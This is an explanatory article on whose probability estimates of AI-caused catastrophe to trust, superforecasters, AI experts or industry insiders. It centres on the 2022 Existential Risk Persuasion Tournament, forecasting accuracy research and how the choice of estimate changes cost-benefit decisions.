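# Whose estimate of AI catastrophe to use: superforecasters, AI experts or industry insiders

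## What the estimates measure and who makes them

Forecasters, researchers and company executives have tried to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad risks. Humans could turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it. No such catastrophe has happened, so every estimate rests on judgement, and the estimates range from well below 1% to above 50%. Comparing the cost of a safety rule with the harm it might prevent requires an estimate, and the result can depend on whose estimate is used.

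Most of the estimates come from three groups. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. The case for using their estimates rests on that record, which mainly covers geopolitics and economics. In a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies, Hadshar finds only limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical fields such as AI or to distant dates.

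AI experts have professional knowledge of AI or its risks, but studies differ on who qualifies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) recruited 339 people from industry, academia and policy. Other surveys include only people who have published papers at AI conferences, so a lawyer who drafts AI regulation may count as an expert in one study but not in another.

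Industry insiders are current or former employees or executives of companies that build frontier AI. They can see models before release and know how carefully a company tests them. Their estimates usually reach the public through interviews and social media posts, so each speaker chooses which outcome to estimate and over what period. These estimates are often called p(doom). Scribner notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The expert and insider groups overlap because expert panels also recruit from industry.

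### Probabilities, scores and base rates

A single probability forecast is hard to call right or wrong. If a forecaster gives an event 80% and it does not happen, that may be bad luck. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, most often with the Brier score: the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. For an event that does happen:

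- A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. A related test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% happen about one time in ten. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict which days will be wet. The Brier score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones.

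Good forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, counted four very deadly pandemics in the past 100 years. That suggests about a 4% chance of one in any given year and a 33.5% chance of at least one over ten years (1 − (1 − 0.04)¹⁰). The group then listed reasons to lower the figure (better treatments, lessons from COVID) and to raise it (less public willingness to accept restrictions).

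There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and the Brier score won't tell us much soon about whose forecasts are more accurate. If no catastrophe occurs by the end of 2030, a forecaster who said 0.35% would score about 0.00001, and one who said 0.01% would score 0.00000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the first estimate was 35 times the second. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one of extreme stakes and "slow accuracy feedback".

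### Which disaster, and by when

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because people answered different questions, rather than because they hold rival views of AI. The best evidence is from cases where the same people answered several questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (the 2022 tournament), superforecasters and experts forecast two outcomes at three dates. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of AI-caused extinction at 0.38%. For 2030, the same group's medians were 0.01% and 0.0001%. The largest of these figures is about 21,000 times the smallest, although both come from the same forecasters.

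Estimates are much higher for smaller disasters. In May and June 2026, the median expert on the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, by the same date at 2%. The two expert estimates are consistent because an event can meet the first threshold and still fall far short of the second.

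Loss of control is harder to place on this scale. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Large numbers of people might survive that, and then neither tournament question would count it. The broader term "existential catastrophe" covers it, because the term includes any permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. A 2023 survey of AI researchers combined the outcomes, asking about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no end date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered. The mean is about three times the median because a minority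 gave very high estimates, so readers also need to know which average a study used.

Wording does not explain all of the differences between estimates. When the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience a slightly altered version of the same question, the mean answer was 50.5%. They attribute the difference largely to who chose to attend, and also to the changed wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. Language models, which are not subject to this self-selection, also gave a fairly high answer when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 of them the 2023 question.

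Insiders' public figures are even less precisely defined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that events would go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization as a whole at 10–25%. That could mean extinction or something well short of it. Dates can also change as people repeat a figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes an Anthropic researcher's estimate for "the next decade" and a few lines later gives the date as 2030. Some insider figures also depend on a condition or lack a date. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an OpenAI employee's reported 70% within three years, which assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, and a former OpenAI and Google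 DeepMind researcher's 50% with no date.

### A worked case: the 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest estimates for the near future from any large expert panel. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

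The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from privacy loss to weapons, and rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, then assuming practical, cost-effective ones. Without new safeguards, the average probability they gave to catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%, and for cyberattacks and weapons, at 21.0%. With the safeguards, both figures fell to 12%.

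The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity. This is about a seventieth of the Delphi study's top figure, but the Delphi study also counted much smaller harms. More than one million deaths was enough, a threshold some 800 times lower. Financial losses of $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy also qualified, even if nobody died. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech publishes, includes other harms such as a "total surveillance state", and the Delphi experts were told to use the highest level that any type of harm reached.

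A $100 billion loss is a realistic possibility. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after pilot testing because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that a smaller harm event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, would happen by 2050, and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. If the second figure assumes that the event happens at all, the overall chance by 2031 is roughly 18%. So when $100 billion in damage is enough to count, the superforecasters' estimate is about as high as the Delphi study's, although the comparison is only approximate because their threshold for deaths was much lower.

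Other differences also widen the gap. The Delphi figures are means and assume no new safeguards, whereas the 0.3% is a median without that assumption. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their experts have no forecasting record, may have volunteered because they were worried, and rated the areas where their own concern was likely to be highest. Neither panel answered the other's question, so it is impossible to tell exactly how much of the gap comes from the wording and how much from the people. Saeri and colleagues warn that their more lenient definition makes comparison with forecasting tournaments difficult.

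That warning was not widely repeated. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) did list deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy as alternatives, but Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". Adding the probabilities of the 24 risks together would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap and the experts never estimated the chance that at least one would become catastrophic.

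### The headline figures side by side

Table rows with the same letter concern the same outcome, and readers can compare them at the same date. Rows with a dash have no counterpart. The panel figures are medians, except for the Delphi study's, which is a mean.

| Compare | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.01% by 2030; 0.73% by 2050; 2.13% by 2100 | Hadshar |
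| A | AI experts, 2022 | Same | 0.35% by 2030; 5% by 2050; 12% by 2100 | Hadshar |
| A | AI experts, 2026 | Same | 0.3% by 2030; 2% by 2050; 5% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| B | Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.0001% by 2030; 0.03% by 2050; 0.38% by 2100 | Hadshar |
| B | AI experts, 2022 | Same | 0.02% by 2030; 1.1% by 2050; 3% by 2100 | Hadshar |
| B, roughly | Anthropic researcher, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Over 10% within ten years | Shendruk |
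| C | AI experts, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| C | Superforecasters, 2026 | Same | 70% by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| – | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5%, no date | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| – | Delphi experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost, or similar | 21.5% by 2030, for the highest-rated risk | Saeri and colleagues |
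| – | Anthropic's chief executive | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | 10–25%, no date | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |

Matching the questions carefully removes only some of the disagreement. In 2022, experts and superforecasters answered identical questions about extinction by 2100, and the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters'. The Anthropic researcher's estimate differs even more. A chance above 10% by about 2036 implies at least that much by 2050, for which the 2022 experts gave 1.1% and the superforecasters 0.03%. The researcher's outcome is also slightly stricter, since it leaves no survivors. A stricter outcome should be less likely, so the definitions can't explain why the researcher's estimate is higher, although the four years of AI progress between the estimates might explain part of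 the gap.

### What an eightfold gap does to a decision

A measure that removed a tenth of the risk of extinction this century would lower it by 0.3 percentage points if the risk is 3%, and by 0.038 points if the risk is 0.38%. With about 8 billion people alive, those reductions are equivalent to avoiding 24 million and 3 million deaths, respectively.

If we value each life at $1 million, for illustration, and ignore future generations, the benefit is $24 trillion on the experts' estimate and $3 trillion on the superforecasters'. The choice of estimate therefore changes the result of a cost-benefit test only for measures that cost between $3 trillion and $24 trillion, which is a wide range. For example, a measure that costs $10 trillion in lost growth passes on the experts' estimate but fails on the superforecasters'. The calculation assumes that the measure removes the same share of the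 risk whichever estimate is right. Someone whose estimate is low because they expect governments to step in anyway may think that a new rule would remove a smaller share.

Some decisions depend on a threshold instead. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk management frameworks and would trigger mandatory safeguards. The Delphi study's 21.5% is well above that threshold and the other panel's 0.3% is far below it, so a regulator has to decide which catastrophe the rule covers before it can meaningfully choose between the panels.

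## The 2022 tournament and the gap it found

The eightfold gap over AI-caused extinction comes from the 2022 tournament, which put superforecasters and experts on the same teams to see whether arguing would bring their estimates closer. Two of its organisers, the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, applied for funding in 2021. At the time, the best-known estimates of such risks came from one person, the philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he could find no systematic survey of what larger groups thought. Earlier definitions of AI risk ranged from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone, so the organisers spent about six months writing their own, some of them three pages long.

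*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) presents the results in more than 750 pages, and the *International Journal of Forecasting* later published a version of it.

### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Williams gives these figures in a summary written with the organisers, and the full report breaks its 80 experts down by field. Hadshar's summary swaps the two numbers, but its own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, more than the 80 it says took part.

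Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate. The other 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general. The tournament's "AI expert" median for AI catastrophe comes from 30 people's answers, and the one for extinction comes from 29.

The superforecasters came from Tetlock's earlier research, where they had forecast things like foreign elections and the price of gold. The organisers wrote to many of them personally and posted on the forum where superforecasters coordinate. Three told Karger they would rather not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters who joined were more worried than superforecasters in general.

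To find experts, the organisers contacted research labs, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts judged each applicant's publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. The organisers took more AI specialists than climate specialists because the tournament had more questions about AI. Karger calls the resulting group a convenience sample. It drew heavily on the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already saw AI as a leading threat.

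The labels "superforecaster" and "expert" describe how participants qualified for the tournament, and are only a rough guide to what they knew. At least one superforecaster had a doctorate in machine learning.

### From private forecasts to mixed teams

Participants made their first forecasts alone in June 2022, without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts from all fields, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and had written more than five million words by the time the tournament closed on 31 October.

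Every participant had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost.

*Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the original sign-up form from Phil Tetlock's research team, described a competition on both accuracy and persuasiveness. Paying for accuracy was straightforward for the shorter-range questions. The organisers set aside part of their grant for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which people do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is one such rule. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

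Such payments don't work for forecasts about 2100, because few people care about a $10 bonus that far away and nobody could collect it after an extinction. For the long-range questions, the organisers therefore asked participants both for their own forecasts and for predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They paid participants according to how accurately they predicted other people's answers, known as intersubjective accuracy, and the superforecasters did better on this measure. Hadshar lists these incentives among the tournament's advantages over ordinary surveys. But the headline medians come from the participants' own forecasts, which Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris as "unincentivised", so on the questions that matter most here the tournament resembled a long and unusually careful survey.

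To reward persuasion, the organisers paid cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. These votes were an imperfect measure of persuasion, because a comment can be useful to a teammate who already agrees with it.

### The medians for 2100

The table shows median forecasts for 2100. The superforecasters' and AI experts' figures come from Hadshar. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the figures for the other experts.

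| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 20% (all fields) | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% (all fields) | 6 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) | 5.6 |
| AI-caused extinction | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) | 7.9 |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.5% (nuclear experts) | about 7 |
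| Extinction through asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% | about 1 |

The 6% and 1% figures are for all causes, but people sometimes cite them as estimates for AI alone. Karger himself used them that way later in the same interview.

Karger found the largest disagreement on AI. The gap was 2.6 percentage points for AI and 0.4 for nuclear extinction, though the nuclear gap was nearly as large when measured as a multiple.

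The groups agreed almost exactly on asteroids and similar hazards. Karger had wondered beforehand whether experts would give higher numbers for everything, perhaps because they handle small probabilities badly, and this result is evidence against that. Both groups could start from the base rate of asteroid impacts in the geological record, but there is no base rate for AI.

The two AI rows show that most of the eightfold gap in the extinction medians comes from disagreement over whether AI would cause a catastrophe in the first place. The groups were fairly close on how likely such a catastrophe was to go on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median puts that chance at roughly 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts, though medians don't divide exactly.

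Several participants have defended low estimates of extinction risk by arguing that it would be very hard to kill everyone. One superforecaster called fewer than 5,000 survivors an extreme requirement, since an AI would have to reach nomads in the desert, tribes in the Amazon and billionaires in bunkers. This is a reasonable argument about extinction, but it does much less to explain why the superforecasters' estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity was also so much lower than the experts'.

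The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, about twice their figure for AI, but they thought nuclear war was only a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in the later survey, when asked how to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin, which would explain how the two groups could disagree eightfold about the risk and still agree on where extra money should go.

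### How far each group disagreed with itself

The individual answers, which the organisers published, differed much more than the medians did. The highest superforecaster estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, not counting those who answered exactly zero.

The AI experts' answers were closer together. Apart from two very low outliers, they were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Their answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 experts on long-run risks in general agreed most about 2100, but their answers still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

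The groups also overlapped. The superforecaster who thought the 5,000-survivor requirement so extreme still put the risk at about 3%, the same as the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' 0.38% is also a median. Half of them gave lower estimates, some by many orders of magnitude, while a few gave estimates close to the experts'.

The published confidence intervals can mislead readers about how much a group's members disagree. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the interval is only two to five times the lower end. But the interval measures how precisely the sample estimates the group's median, and it would stay narrow even if the highest and lowest individual forecasts were very far apart.

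### What they expected from AI itself

The superforecasters gave low risks even though they expected a great deal of progress in AI. Their median date for an advanced AI system, which the question defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts. They thought an AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, while the experts thought this would happen by 2038.

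The groups differed far more on what such systems would do to the economy. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%. Karger thinks this suggests why the groups disagree about risk, since someone can expect very capable AI and still expect society to absorb it gradually, under regulation.

A survey of participants after the tournament provides a partial test. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that a given kind of AI had arrived by 2070. The first row below gives respondents' original AI forecasts, so its medians differ slightly from those for the whole tournament.

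| Assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

Assuming that human-level AI arrives narrows the gap only a little. Assuming explosive economic growth narrows it to a factor of three, which fits Karger's suggestion. But the evidence is thin. Only 23 AI experts answered the conditional questions, the survey didn't define extinction, and the experts' figure was oddly lower for explosive growth than for AI that replaces human labour.

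### How little the argument moved anyone

According to Karger, participants argued mainly about how fast AI would progress, whether developers could align it with human values and whether people would hand it real power. In the team summaries that Hadshar collected, sceptics wrote that people would not give AI control of critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Worried participants replied that people would do so because AI control would be so much more efficient. Each side could follow the other's reasoning on a point like this but could not prove it wrong.

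In their first private forecasts, the superforecasters put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.5% and the AI experts put it at 6%. Their final forecasts were 0.38% and 3%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the experts' estimate fell from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times.

All of the narrowing came from the experts, because both medians fell and the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts' view. Persuasion may explain the experts' change, but Karger also mentions the news at the time, when attention to AI safety was growing. The change passes the usual test of statistical significance only if the forecasts were independent, and they weren't, because the forecasters had spent months reading one another's arguments. Karger concluded that persuasion was "largely a wash".

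Dropouts also complicate the comparison, because 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring how beliefs changed but a smaller one for the final medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have either. We can't check the assumption about those who left.

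### Why the groups did not converge

Karger said the most puzzling scientific question from the tournament was why forecasters with an incentive to persuade each other did not converge. Participants have offered several explanations, many of them about the tournament's format.

Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, wrote that the stages meant for persuasion lasted nearly three months but were mostly unproductive after the first couple of weeks. He also thought that the organisers had spread the effort over too many questions (59), and would have preferred to concentrate on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability. Laird, another participant, doubted that comment threads, where people reply hours or days apart, suited such complex topics, and kept wanting to set up calls instead. A third participant recalled that by the time superforecasters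 and experts met, everyone had been taking part for months and nobody had to post on the forum any more. A member of one team said that only about a third of its people joined the discussion.

Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were of very high quality and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. But he also points out that critics of any study can say people should have tried harder, and that experts spent more hours on this one than on earlier studies of the same risks. Poor engagement now seems less likely to be the main reason the forecasters didn't converge, because a smaller group that focused only on AI in a 2023 follow-up also barely converged.

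Weak incentives probably contributed too. A participant who came to doubt a forecast for 2100 gained nothing directly by changing it. Paying participants to predict the other group's answers encouraged them to learn what their opponents believed, but not to adopt those beliefs.

A deeper obstacle was that each group distrusted how the other reached its numbers. In one exchange that Karger describes, an expert cited Ord's book as the basis for a forecast, a superforecaster replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and they got no further. A forecaster trained to begin with base rates gives little weight to an expert's judgement about an unprecedented event, and the expert may think just as little of base rates for a technology that has never existed.

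McCluskey, who was on the worried side, met the same obstacle. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he found no way to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who believed that nobody knew how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey referred this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which weakened that objection, though he suspected the person had others. A participant on the sceptical side complained that most of the worried forecasters had only a surface knowledge of machine learning and had not engaged with the serious criticisms of their position.

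The tournament restricted discussion of hazardous information, so participants could not make some arguments. One biologist put the risk of biological catastrophe higher than the superforecasters did, because of what synthetic biology now makes possible, but could not persuade them, partly because of this restriction. The same biologist had little to contribute on AI and went along with everyone else's predictions. So the AI specialists' answers are worth keeping separate from those of the other experts, whose AI forecasts may partly reflect what they read from their teammates.

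The disagreement may not have been mainly about AI. People who gave high figures for one risk tended to give high figures for the others, even when the dangers had little in common. Karger thinks this reflects an underlying belief about how fragile the world is, but says it could also reflect general optimism or pessimism, or an expectation that AI will make pandemics and nuclear war more likely. If he is right about fragility, that would help explain why months of exchanging facts about AI systems changed few minds.

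Accuracy scores have not yet settled which group's estimates to use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on such questions and their estimates of existential risk.

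## The case for superforecasters

The tournament's scores haven't favoured either group, so the case for superforecasters begins with older research. For almost 20 years, Tetlock asked experts to predict political and economic events, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. About 280 people, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, made some 28,000 predictions. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that participants divided ten points among three outcomes for each question, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election. Most questions covered the next one to five years. According to Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the questions in 1988 included whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup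 would remove Gorbachev.

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner summed up the results in an essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Qualifications and access to classified information did not affect accuracy, but style of thinking did. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, did worse than random guessing. Foxes, who drew on many sources and readily admitted doubt, did modestly better than random guessing. Gardner and Tetlock concluded that political knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper.

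If the same is true of AI, an expert's deeper knowledge is a weak reason to prefer the expert's estimate. But the 2005 study compared experts with one another and with simple rules, because nobody had yet identified any superforecasters. Tetlock has also objected to people using the study to dismiss expertise. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The study found that experts struggled to beat colleagues from other fields, but not that they were as bad as random guessing.

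### The Good Judgment Project

The evidence on superforecasters comes from tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events such as changes of leadership, pandemics and currency movements. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won by a wide margin every year. Its thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts on over 500 questions. At the end of each year, the team named the top 2% of them "superforecasters" and had them work together in elite groups.

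If those people had been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average the next year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that it stayed high year after year. Skill was fairly stable among the other volunteers too. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 between a forecaster's performance in one year and the next.

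Superforecasters had a mean Brier score (lower is better) of 0.093, about half the 0.189 of untrained volunteers working alone and a third below the 0.136 of volunteers who had received training and worked in teams. Part of the advantage probably came from working in elite groups and from effort, since frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy.

The researchers also tested whether the superforecasters' precision made their forecasts more accurate. They rounded every forecast to one of seven equally wide categories and scored it again. The superforecasters' mean score became 10.4% worse, while the untrained volunteers' became only 0.5% worse, so the superforecasters' finer distinctions contained information. An earlier version of the test suggested that they could reliably distinguish at least 12 levels of probability. That is impressive for a question about an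 election, but the two groups' medians for AI-caused extinction, 0.38% and 3%, would both fall in the lowest of 12 equal categories.

The questions were also much easier to learn from than AI risk. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) gives their horizons as a few weeks to several months, and AI Impacts notes that the organisers looked for questions on which reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. No one has shown that superforecasters are good at estimating a 1-in-300 chance over eight decades.

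No one has shown that either superforecasters or AI experts are good at forecasting AI catastrophe, so the superforecasters' record on other questions still counts in their favour. They have shown that they can turn messy evidence into accurate probabilities, and checking their forecasts against events has repeatedly revealed their mistakes. An AI researcher can have a distinguished career without finding out whether their probabilities are usually too high. The 2022 tournament also gave the superforecasters months to read the experts' arguments, and their estimates stayed low. That makes it harder to attribute those estimates to ignorance of AI, unless the experts knew something they failed to get across.

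### Did they beat analysts with secret information?

In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. The claim is often repeated, including by Mellers and colleagues in 2019. If it were right, it would be the best single piece of evidence for preferring superforecasters to experts, because the generalists would have been more accurate with less information.

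The main evidence is a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament programme at IARPA. It compared the Good Judgment Project's best method with the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market, in which analysts traded on whether events would happen. The method was 34.7% more accurate than the market on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014.

That method pooled the superforecasters with the project's ordinary volunteers, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler confirm in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*. Both work for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, and they acknowledge that no data compare superforecasters directly with analysts.

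Much of the margin may also have come from how the project combined its forecasts. Its algorithm gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1 to correct for the caution that averaging produces. The analysts' market did neither. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of the research, reports that the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when they traded in a prediction market of their own. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

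Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler reply with an indirect comparison. The following year, the project ran a market for superforecasters only, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the pooled method's. If the pooled method beat the analysts' market by 34.7%, the superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts too. The inference is reasonable, but it links two years with different questions. They also point out that the project was 35–72% more accurate than the four rival teams, though those teams were not made up of subject experts.

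The analysts' market may not have been a good measure of expertise either. Analysts chose which questions to answer, and a reader of the review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) disputes a claim that the market was more accurate than the agencies' ordinary reports. If Mandel is right to doubt it, beating the market doesn't show that forecasters beat the analysts at their normal work.

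Few other studies compare forecasters with experts. Technicalities and colleagues, who reviewed them, judged that the best one found forecasters and health professionals about equally accurate. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The reviewers were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but found no good evidence of a large advantage over experts. They also gave a 40% chance that expertise makes a significant difference in complex fields such as machine learning.

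### What Clancy's choice did to his results

The fullest published argument for siding with the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament is about biology. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether speeding up science does more good than harm if it also helps terrorists engineer deadly viruses sooner. Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the tournament's forecasts to estimate the danger and found that the answer could depend on which group he believed. He left risks from AI itself out of the model, partly because companies drive progress in AI, whereas most basic research in biology happens at universities.

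The table shows the annual risks he derived from each group's forecasts, for a future period in which engineered pandemics have become much easier to cause. It also shows what his model implies from those risks, with the return on science given as a multiple of the benefit from giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added annual death rate | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
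| Annual chance of extinction | 0.00016% (1 in 625,000) | 0.02286% (1 in 4,375) |
| Return on science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Value of the future above which faster science is harmful | 19,000–91,000 years | 95–472 years |

The two groups' estimates of the death rate differ by a factor of 18, but this hardly matters to the decision. Science would have to add about 0.13% a year to the death rate for its harms to cancel out its benefits, and both estimates are well below that.

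The annual extinction risks differ by a factor of 143, and here the choice can reverse the result. In the model, a year of extra scientific progress brings the dangerous period forward by a year, and so adds one more year in which extinction could happen. Clancy measures the value of the long-run future in years of wellbeing for everyone alive today. On the superforecasters' figures, the ordinary benefits of a year of science are worth about 0.03 of such a year, or 11 days. Faster science is harmful if the expected loss from extinction is greater:

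extra chance of extinction × value of the future > 0.03 years

With an extra chance of 1 in 625,000, the future would have to be worth more than about 19,000 years. On the experts' figures, the benefits shrink to about eight days because more people die in ordinary pandemics. The extinction risk is also far higher, so the threshold falls to 95 years. (The upper figures in the table come from a simpler model that values improvements in health more highly.)

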